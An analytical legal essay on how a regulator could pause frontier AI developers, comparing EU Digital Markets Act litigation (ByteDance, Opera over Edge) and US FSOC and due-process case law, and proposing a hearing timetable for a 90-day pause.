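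A pending sanctions case could affect how much a regulator must disclose. Global Sanctions' *AG Biondi opinion in MegaFon* (2026) describes how the Russian telecoms company MegaFon asked the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, why it was on a sanctions list and what the evidence was. The Council replied that it did not have to say and pointed to the general criterion for listing. The General Court accepted this, holding that the Council could rely on it being "presumed to be known to all" that a major Russian operator supports the military in wartime. It also held that the Council could produce its evidence for the first time in court.

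Advocate General Biondi, who also advised on ByteDance's appeal, concluded that the General Court had made several errors. If the Court of Justice agrees, an EU regulator would take a serious risk by naming a developer only because it is widely known to be among the most advanced.

### How early the record closes

A hearing also limits what a company can argue later, because American courts reviewing an agency's decision generally will not consider an issue that the company failed to raise with the agency. MetLife had told FSOC that its foreign investments did not count as financial activities, because the statute counts only investments that comply with state law. In court it conceded that investments by ALICO, a largely foreign insurer it had bought in 2010, complied with Delaware law, but it gave two new reasons why they should not count. Collyer held that MetLife had waived both by leaving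 them out of its complaint and, apparently, its submissions to FSOC. She added that they would have failed anyway.

Collyer applied the rule to FSOC as well. FSOC's fallback argument was that it had explained any change of position, but its lawyer first raised this at the court hearing, so Collyer treated it as waived.

The DMA closes the record much earlier. MetLife could add material until after its hearing, but ByteDance had to submit its material by the day of its notification, the first day of the formal process.

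The Commission's procedural rules also require a company to state which of the three requirements each argument concerns. The judges rejected ByteDance's chart of competing services partly on this ground. ByteDance had included some of the data in its notification, but to dispute that TikTok was an important gateway, not that its position was entrenched.

This rule is strict even for a company whose evidence is past user numbers. A developer that ran a biology test to show its model lacked a dangerous skill might later want to use the same result to show its safeguards worked. Under a rule like the DMA's, it could lose that argument because it filed the result in the wrong annex. A pause regulator has no good reason to copy the rule, since it has to read the test result anyway.

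### The duties that continue during a lawsuit

A lawsuit does not normally suspend a designation. Under the EU treaties, a Commission decision stays in force unless a court suspends it, and the same is generally true of American agency decisions. This mattered less for MetLife because the Federal Reserve had written no specific standards for the company when FSOC designated it. ByteDance had six months to prepare, and then had to comply while its case continued.

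ByteDance sued on 16 November 2023 and asked for an expedited procedure, offering to drop some of its arguments to get it. The court agreed in December, held a hearing in April and ruled in July, eight months after ByteDance sued (Pingen 2024, in *DMA*). That is fast for a case of this size, but by then TikTok had been subject to the DMA's main duties for four months.

The appeal has been slower, taking more than 19 months to reach a hearing, and TikTok has had to follow the DMA's rules throughout. If a pause lasted as long as this litigation, a developer that eventually won its challenge would have lost several generations of models.

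### Why ByteDance could not suspend its designation

ByteDance also applied for interim relief, a court order suspending the designation until the judgment. An EU court grants it only if the applicant has a plausible case, urgently needs protection from serious and irreparable harm, and has interests that outweigh the other side's. The President of the General Court (2024) refused the application on 9 February 2024 because ByteDance had not shown urgency. The order came a month before the compliance deadline, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Dismisses TikTok's Request for Interim Measures*.

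According to Cleary Gottlieb's *General Court Rejects ByteDance’s Application for Interim Measures* (2024), ByteDance objected to two duties in particular. One restricts a gatekeeper from combining users' data across its services. The other requires it to give the Commission an independently audited description of how it profiles consumers. ByteDance feared that competitors would learn confidential information about its business.

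The President found ByteDance's fears about disclosing confidential information too vague. Law Library's *TikTok and the Digital Markets Act* quotes the order's criticism of "abstract references to confidential information". ByteDance had not specified what the information was or why it was valuable. Some of its competitors had to make the same disclosures. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that ByteDance had not shown a real risk that secret information would get out.

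ByteDance also failed to establish urgency on the basis of financial harm. EU judges assess such harm against the size of the company and, where relevant, its corporate group. IRIS Merlin's *CJEU* reports that ByteDance had not claimed that its financial losses would be serious and irreparable. Since ByteDance had not shown urgency, the President did not consider whether its case was plausible or how to balance the interests. LexBlog describes the order as setting the standard for later applications by gatekeepers.

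A paused developer could produce much better evidence of harm than ByteDance did. It could show which training run it had to stop, how many researchers had left and which customers had cancelled their contracts. But if a court compared the harm with the size of the group, Google could find it harder to show serious harm than a start-up with a single model, even if Google lost far more money. Google's other businesses would keep it solvent, while the start-up could say that the pause might bankrupt it.

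### What an American judge would ask

American courts use a four-part test for interim relief. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a company that wants a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction would be in the public interest. The test for a stay, which suspends an agency's decision during review, is very similar. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court said that probable success and irreparable harm matter most, and that the other two factors merge when the opponent is the government.

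Courts do not usually treat lost money as irreparable harm, because they can order compensation later. But a company generally cannot recover such losses from the federal government, so some American judges do treat them as irreparable. A developer would have an even stronger argument if a pause made it lose key researchers or its lead over competitors.

The regulator would therefore probably concentrate on the public interest, where *Winter* would help it. In that case, environmental groups had obtained restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training because the sound could injure whales. The Supreme Court removed the restrictions it was asked to review, holding that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to the whales, even if that harm was irreparable. A judge could similarly accept that a pause would badly damage a developer and still refuse to suspend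 the pause, because suspending it wrongly might help someone release a pathogen.

The regulator would not always win. In 2021, Xiaomi obtained a preliminary injunction against its listing as a Chinese military company because the Pentagon's evidence was weak. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's supply-chain designation in April 2026, but it weighed the request against military needs during a war. A judge could well suspend a pause that rested on a single questionable evaluation.

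### Acting before the hearing

Dodd-Frank allows for dangers that leave no time for a hearing first. Under section 113(f), FSOC can waive the usual notice and hearing if two-thirds of its members, including the chairperson, find this "necessary or appropriate" to prevent or reduce a threat to financial stability. FSOC must tell the company within 24 hours, and the company then has ten days to request a hearing. FSOC must hold the hearing within 15 days of the request and give its final decision within 30 days of the hearing, after which the company can sue.

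FSOC has never used this power. The waiver removes only the earlier hearing, so FSOC would still need grounds for the designation. A pause law could copy the procedure, but it would also have to satisfy the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking liberty or property without due process of law.

Due process usually requires a hearing before the government acts. Courts decide how much process is required by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest in acting without that procedure. A developer facing a pause stands to lose a great deal, but the government's interest is also very large if the danger is real and imminent, so the outcome would depend heavily on the risk of a mistake.

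The Supreme Court has long allowed the government to act first in an emergency. In 1908 it let Chicago's health inspectors seize poultry they considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards if they were wrong. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to a pause. The Court upheld a federal law that allowed inspectors to shut down a mining operation immediately if they found an imminent danger to public health or safety. It noted that the statute defined the danger, that an operator could get an answer to a request for temporary relief within five days, and that an order generally expired after 30 days unless the government held a hearing.

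A developer could rely on *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), in which New York's racing authorities suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. State law presumed that the trainer was responsible. The Supreme Court accepted that the authorities could suspend him before a hearing on the basis of the test. But it held that the lack of a guaranteed prompt hearing afterwards was unconstitutional, because he could have served the whole suspension before getting a decision.

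A pause based on a failed evaluation would be much like Barchi's suspension. The regulator could probably act on the result before hearing the developer, but it could not make the developer wait, say, 90 days for a decision on a 90-day pause.

*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) gives only limited support for such a wait. The Court upheld a law under which a bank official whom regulators had suspended could wait up to 90 days for a hearing and decision. But a grand jury had already indicted the official, which gave some independent assurance that the suspension was justified, and the suspension could last until the criminal case ended. A pause regulator could provide a similar check by having an independent laboratory repeat the evaluation before it issues the order, but it would still have to decide well before day 90.

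EU courts also allow some measures without a prior hearing. When the EU first freezes the assets of a suspected terrorist, it can give its reasons afterwards, because a warning would let the person move the money. When it renews the freeze, it must normally disclose new evidence and hear the person first. A surprise pause would be harder to justify on this ground, since a developer cannot move a data centre overnight. But the developer could release a model or copy its weights to another country within hours. The regulator could forbid only these two acts for two weeks, and hear the developer before stopping any training.

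### Going to court before blocking a model

Anthropic's draft bill would give developers much stronger protection, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court at a hearing before it could block a model. FSOC and the Commission hold their own hearings and then decide whether their own proposals were right.

This would reduce the risk that officials punish a company they dislike, but it would also leave the model available until the judge ruled. If the bill left the ordinary rules of federal courts in place, they could shorten that period. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side. The order can last up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same length of time. The Commerce Department would still need enough evidence on the first day to persuade a judge who owed its experts no deference.

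The draft is also poorly suited to an industry-wide pause. It covers a model's release or use, so it probably wouldn't cover a rival still training its model. And a danger two months away might not count as "imminent", the word the draft uses. Anthropic's promised revisions could change either point.

A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting the regulator stop a developer on its own authority for two weeks and requiring a court order for anything longer. The regulator could then respond to an emergency the same day, and a hostile official could do only limited damage without a judge's approval.

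### Fitting a hearing into 90 days

FSOC's ordinary procedure would be too slow for a regulator that wanted to pause a developer for 90 days while the industry improved its safeguards, because the hearing and decision alone can take 120 days. The emergency procedure in section 113(f) is faster, but if each side used all its available time, FSOC would hold the hearing on day 26 and issue its final decision on day 56. The developer could sue as late as day 86, four days before the pause ended.

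A developer that requested the hearing on day 1 would have a final decision by day 46, which would leave 44 days for the court. The General Court took 85 days to reject ByteDance's application for interim relief, although its President can provisionally suspend a decision within days if necessary.

A pause law would therefore need shorter deadlines of its own. This invented timetable borrows from the existing procedures where it can.

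| Day | Step | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator orders the pause and sends the developer its reasons and test data | FSOC has 24 hours to notify a company in an emergency |
| 5 | A senior official who did not work on the order rules on any request to lift it | Mining law sets the same limit |
| 7 | The developer submits its written response | ByteDance had seven days |
| 14 | The regulator holds an oral hearing with experts from both sides | FSOC has 15 days from the company's request |
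| 21 | The regulator confirms, narrows or withdraws the order | FSOC has 30 days from the hearing |
| 24 | The developer sues and asks the court to suspend the pause | A company has 30 days to challenge an FSOC designation |
| 38 | The judge rules on the request | A temporary restraining order can last 14 days |
| 60 | The regulator considers new test results and proposes an extension if it wants one | FSOC must review each designation once a year |
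| 75 | The regulator hears the developer on the extension | FSOC allows up to 60 days between a proposal and a hearing |
| 90 | The pause ends unless the regulator has issued a new decision | A mining order can expire after 30 days |

The tightest deadline is the written response, due on day 7. One week is enough to explain a known test result, but it may be too short to run a new evaluation and have independent experts check it. The developer should therefore be able to submit new results at the hearing and again before day 60. The regulator could also prepare much of the case in advance, as the Commission did when it met ByteDance before the notification. If developers above a certain size had to keep their test results, security audits and training plans on file with the regulator, a hearing could focus on what had changed.

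The pause would be too short for a market investigation or for court review at the pace of past cases. The General Court took 244 days to give an expedited judgment in ByteDance's case, and Collyer ruled 468 days after FSOC designated MetLife. Even the DMA's faster type of market investigation takes about five months. The ruling on day 38 would probably be the only one a court made during the pause, so the judge should have the regulator's full record, not just a summary.

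A court could still rule on the designation after the pause had ended. American judges normally dismiss a case when nothing remains to decide, but they make an exception for disputes that end too quickly for a full review and are likely to arise again between the same parties. A developer whose next model might fail the same evaluation would have a good chance of qualifying for that exception. Winning would limit what the regulator could do next time, though it would not make up for the 90 days already lost.

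The regulator can sometimes hold the hearing before the pause. If a rival is two months from the danger level, the regulator could send it the evidence, receive its response a week later, hold the hearing on day 14 and order the pause on day 21, with more than a month to spare. If the regulator ordered the pause without a hearing in that case, a court would probably ask why. If the rival's test scores suggest that it will reach the danger level in two weeks, this schedule would be a week too slow, and the regulator would have to order the pause before the hearing.

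## Challenges over companies left off the list

A regulator working to deadlines this short will probably name the developers it has the best evidence against and leave the others for later. The companies it leaves out can keep training and win over a paused developer's customers and researchers. The paused developer may then sue because a similar rival can still train. A competitor may also sue to make the regulator name another company.

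In a case the EU's General Court decided in 2024, ByteDance argued that the Commission had treated other companies more generously. Opera, a Norwegian browser company, sued because the Commission had not listed Microsoft's browser, Edge. The court ruled against Opera on 2 September 2026 but held that it had the right to sue.

### How Edge stayed off the list

In July 2023, Microsoft told the European Commission that Edge met all the DMA's numerical thresholds but was not an important gateway between businesses and consumers. On 5 September, the Commission opened a market investigation into Edge, the same day it designated ByteDance without one. According to the Commission's *Commission decision opening a market investigation* (2023), Microsoft had supported its argument with outside data, its own estimates and published studies.

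The most important evidence was how little people used Edge. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 12.2.2024* (2024), which closed the investigation, put Edge at 5.8% of web page views in Europe in December 2022, compared with 59% for Chrome and 22% for Safari. Some competitors objected that these figures, from the analytics company StatCounter, covered too few websites. So the Commission checked them against data from two other companies, which put Edge at 5.6% and 5.8%.

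Edge could pass the threshold of 45 million monthly users despite such a small share because the threshold doesn't measure how much each person uses a service. Someone who opens Edge once a month to download another browser counts as much as someone who uses it all day.

The Commission also relied on the fact that Microsoft does not control Edge's engine, the software that turns a website's code into a page on the screen. Microsoft had stopped making its own engine because many websites did not work well with it and users were leaving. Edge now uses the Chromium project's engine, Blink, as does Google's Chrome. Businesses therefore have to make their websites work with Blink, whatever Microsoft wants.

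Microsoft installs Edge on Windows computers, rewards manufacturers for making it the default browser and shows messages to people who try to download a competitor. But even on Windows, Edge had only 20–30% of browsing time, compared with 50–60% for Chrome. Most competitors told the Commission that Edge was an important gateway, but fewer than a third of the businesses and other companies it asked agreed, and about a third called Edge less relevant or not relevant. The businesses' answers were better evidence, because businesses are the ones a gatekeeper could exploit and they had less to gain from a designation than competitors did.

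Microsoft's rebuttal succeeded where ByteDance's failed mainly because Microsoft submitted data on actual use, and did so on time. Edge was also much smaller relative to its main competitor than TikTok was. For an AI developer presumed dangerous because of its computing power, the comparable evidence would be an independently confirmed test score.

Microsoft also argued that listing Edge and its search engine, Bing, would only strengthen Google. In the part of its decision on Bing, the Commission refused to consider this argument because it did not concern the characteristics of the service. A developer that argued a pause would only help a more dangerous rival could get the same answer if the pause law used the DMA's test.

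### Whether a competitor can sue

If the Commission had listed Edge, Microsoft would have had to show Edge users a choice of browsers. Opera would probably have been one of the options, since it was the fifth most used browser on personal computers in Europe.

Under the EU treaties, a company can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if the decision concerns it "directly and individually". The company has to show that the decision itself changes its position and affects it in a way that sets it apart from other companies. This is harder to judge under the DMA because the law gives competitors no official role, although the Commission relies on them for information, as MLex noted in its report on the hearing.

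The Commission argued that Opera had hardly taken part in the investigation. Opera had answered a questionnaire late and incompletely, and had not claimed at the time that Edge was an important gateway. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that the judges found Opera's answers thin but sufficient. A competitor has no right to take part unless the Commission contacts it, so the Commission could not blame Opera for volunteering so little.

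Opera's position in the market set it apart. Its browser had nearly as many page views as Edge, and Opera had designed it to work well on Windows. A choice screen would have shown the browser to about as many people as already used it. The decision also concerned Opera directly, because it took effect without any further step by the Commission.

By the same reasoning, an AI developer could probably challenge a decision to leave out a close competitor, especially if the developer was itself under a pause. A member of the public who feared a pathogen attack would find this much harder, because the danger would not affect them differently from anyone else. The people a pause is meant to protect might therefore have less access to the court than a company trying to slow a competitor.

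### Why Opera lost

Opera made a single claim in four parts (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-357/24*, 2024). It first objected that the usage figures were an economic argument about market definition, which the DMA rules out. The judges replied that the Commission had compared browsers without defining a market. The comparison was relevant because it showed how much businesses needed Edge to reach people.

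Opera then argued that Microsoft could change Blink, since the code is open to everyone. The judges accepted that Microsoft could alter its own copy, but doing so would risk bringing back the faults that had made it give up its old engine. Changes to the shared version need approval from a Chromium administrator. Opera identified one feature that Microsoft controlled, which lets websites ask users for permission to use certain cookies. But it did not explain how Microsoft could use this feature to influence a large share of businesses.

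Opera's third argument was that Edge is "the gatekeeper through which users on Windows must pass" to download another browser, according to The Next Web's *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*. The judges agreed that people use Edge for that first download but pointed out that Chrome and Firefox had overcome this obstacle. This answer is less convincing for smaller browsers like Opera, which can't advertise on the world's most popular search engine as Google can for Chrome.

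Finally, Opera argued that the Commission's reasons were not enough to rebut the presumption, and that the Commission should have considered factors such as network effects and the difficulty of switching browsers. The judges held that the DMA requires the Commission to consider those factors only for companies below the thresholds.

The judges held that the Commission must investigate carefully and impartially, and consider relevant evidence that it has or could reasonably obtain, not only what Microsoft submitted. But Opera could identify no specific evidence that the Commission had ignored. The Commission had asked competitors in its questionnaire for any other observations, and Opera had offered none. A developer that thinks a competitor is dangerous should therefore send the regulator its evidence during the inquiry, even if the law gives the developer no formal role.

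The General Court of the European Union dismissed Opera's action in its entirety, according to its press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026). Opera could appeal until about 12 November. Even if Opera had won, the Commission would only have had to decide again.

### ByteDance's complaint about unequal treatment

Last, ByteDance argued that the Commission had accepted other companies' arguments without figures but had rejected its own. Equal treatment, a general principle of EU law, requires an institution to treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless it has an objective justification for doing otherwise.

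In the closing part of its *Judgment of the General Court (Eighth Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2024), the court said that decisions about other companies do not bind the Commission, a point it later repeated in Meta's case. The court also said that the decisions ByteDance cited concerned services other than social networks, and that ByteDance had not explained why those services operated in comparable circumstances.

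The second answer would be less useful against an AI developer. A search engine and a social network attract users in different ways, but two developers training general-purpose models are in much the same business. If their models took the same biology test, a court could compare them easily.

The named developer would also face the EU courts' long-standing rule that nobody can rely on an unlawful act that benefited someone else. If the regulator should have named both developers but named only one, the named developer cannot use that breach of the law to demand its own release. It would do better to argue that the law did not require the regulator to name either developer, and that the regulator recognised this only in the rival's case.

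### Like cases in American law

American courts require an agency to treat similar cases alike or explain why it has not. *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965) arose after the Federal Communications Commission refused to renew a small Florida radio station's licence because its owners had produced rigged television quiz shows. The FCC had renewed the licences of NBC, which had broadcast some of those shows. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back, saying the FCC had to explain why the differences between the two companies mattered under the statute, not just list them.

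The ruling entitled the station to an explanation, not a licence. In a pause case, the regulator could respond to such a ruling by releasing the named developer, explaining why it treated the developer and its rival differently, or naming the rival as well. If both models are dangerous, naming the rival would best serve the law's purpose, so a developer that sued over unequal treatment might get its rival paused but remain paused itself.

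An agency can also deal with companies one at a time. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a maker of car parts asked the Supreme Court to postpone an order against its unlawful pricing until the Federal Trade Commission had acted against its competitors. The Court refused because the agency was better placed to decide whether to act against a whole industry or start with one company. In *FTC v. Universal-Rundle* (1967), a small maker of bathroom fixtures made a similar request, saying that larger competitors offered the same discounts. It also lost, but the Court warned that the agency could not "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators in an industry".

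These cases would help a pause regulator that named the most advanced developer first and was visibly examining the others. But Moog only had to change its prices, while a paused developer would have to stop its main work. A start-up that could run out of money during a pause might persuade a judge that its case is the one the Court warned about, particularly if the regulator had no plan to examine its larger competitors.

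FSOC faced a version of this complaint while reviewing MetLife. In July 2014 it decided to study the risks of asset management across the industry instead of concentrating on individual companies. MetLife could reasonably ask why insurers did not get the same treatment. Judge Collyer rescinded MetLife's designation on other grounds.

### Suing a regulator that has not acted

A competitor that wants an American regulator to name another company would find it harder to get into court than Opera did. Dodd-Frank gives only the company that FSOC names a right to challenge the designation. Anyone else would have to rely on the general law on agency inaction.

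The main obstacle to these challenges is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs for executions. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because the agency must choose how to spend limited resources. Judges can review the decision if the statute limits that choice. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Court added that a judge can order an agency to act only if the law requires it to take a specific action.

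Under Dodd-Frank, FSOC "may" designate a company that meets the test, so a court would probably not order it to do so. If a pause law said that the regulator "shall" name every developer whose model reached 60% on a set test, a competitor with proof that a rival's model had reached that score would have a much better case.

The competitor would also have to show that the statute protects its interest. In 1988, the D.C. Circuit ruled that an association of waste-treatment companies could not sue for stricter environmental rules, because the law was meant to protect health and the environment, not increase the companies' sales. The Supreme Court has since said that this test is not especially demanding. A developer could argue that Congress wanted the pause to bind competitors equally, so that no company would gain by being less careful.

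Congress could give outsiders a clearer way to ask for a developer to be added to the list. Under the Endangered Species Act, anyone can petition the government to list a species. The government should normally say within 90 days whether the petition has enough evidence to justify a review. If it does, a decision is due within a year of the petition, and the petitioner can challenge a refusal in court. A pause law could use the same steps with deadlines of days instead of months. The regulator would need to reject weak petitions quickly, because every developer would have a commercial reason to file one against its competitors.

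### How companies leave the list

Of the four companies FSOC designated, only MetLife sued, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *Resistance Is Not Always Futile* (2016). FSOC took the other three off the list when it reviewed them. It has to review each designation at least once a year and lift it if the company no longer meets the standard. Lifting a designation takes the same majority as making one.

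| Company or service | Named | Left the list | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | It had sold more than half its assets and relied much less on short-term funding |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC found that it had sold businesses and reduced its riskier financial activities |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC reassessed how far its distress would spread and how well state regulators supervised it |
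| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Judge Collyer rescinded the designation |
| Facebook Marketplace | September 2023 | April 2025 | It had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 |

GE Capital is the best example of a company that became less dangerous because it was designated. General Electric sold most of its lending business and no longer owned a US bank, so FSOC could cite changes in the company itself.

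Prudential's release is harder to reconcile with the original decision, because the insurer had more assets in 2018 than when FSOC named it. The main change was in FSOC's view of how much harm the company's failure would do. An agency may change its view if it explains why, but when a designation depends so heavily on who is assessing the company, companies have little idea how to earn their release.

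Prudential also had a good reason to complain about unequal treatment. It stayed on the list for two and a half years after Collyer's ruling, while MetLife, a larger insurer in the same business, was off it. Prudential had contested its designation before FSOC but had not sued within the 30 days the law allowed, so MetLife's court victory gave it an advantage over Prudential.

Under Article 4 of the DMA, the Commission can reconsider a designation at any time if the facts change substantially or if it relied on incomplete or incorrect information. It must also review each gatekeeper at least every three years and look for new ones at least once a year. In March 2024, Meta asked the Commission to reconsider its designation of Marketplace. The Commission took more than 13 months to agree, and the annulment that Euronews reported in June 2026 came more than a year after that.

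A review can also add a company to the list. The Commission said in 2024 that Edge might become more important as Microsoft added AI features, and promised to keep monitoring it. Browser Choice Alliance's *EU court ruling preserves status quo*, a statement from a group that includes Opera, asks the Commission to look at Edge again because some of its data are from 2022. This argument is stronger than most of those Opera made in court because it doesn't require the Commission to admit a mistake.

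### Keeping records on developers the regulator does not name

A pause regulator would need a written record for every developer it seriously considered, including those it left out. The record should give the evidence, its date, the reason for not naming the developer and what would make the regulator reconsider. Without this, the regulator might first have to explain the difference between two companies in court, which would usually be too late.

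Suppose the regulator names a developer whose model scored 63% on a biology test but leaves out a competitor whose model scored 64%, because the competitor protects its model better against theft. This could be a good reason if theft is the main danger, but the regulator would need to have examined security at both companies. If it had audited only the competitor, the named developer could fairly say it never had the chance to earn the same exemption.

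A record should also distinguish a developer that passed the test from one the regulator has not tested. On the first day of a pause, "we have not tested this company yet" is an honest reason, and an American court would probably accept it under *Moog*. By day 60 it would be a poor reason, particularly if the regulator had the power to order a test. The regulator should therefore set a date for deciding on any rival with no test result, like developer B in the earlier example.

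Much of this evidence would be confidential. The named developer would want to see its competitor's test results and security audit, and the competitor would object. The regulator could publish the scores and a short reason for each decision, and give the rest to the judge.

The regulator would also have to say in advance what would end a pause for a particular developer. GE Capital could sell its loans, but a developer cannot make a trained model less capable by using less computing power next month. The developer could instead add safeguards and pass an independent test of them, or retrain the model without the dangerous material. It could also delete the model, though the regulator would need to check the developer's servers and backups first. Each option needs a deadline for the regulator's answer, perhaps two weeks, because a review as slow as Marketplace's would take more than four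 times as long as a 90-day pause.

If the regulator found that the test itself overstated the danger, it should review every developer it had named because of that test. Otherwise the first developer to ask for a review would be released from the pause while its competitors stayed paused on the same faulty evidence, and each competitor would have a strong case for equal treatment.
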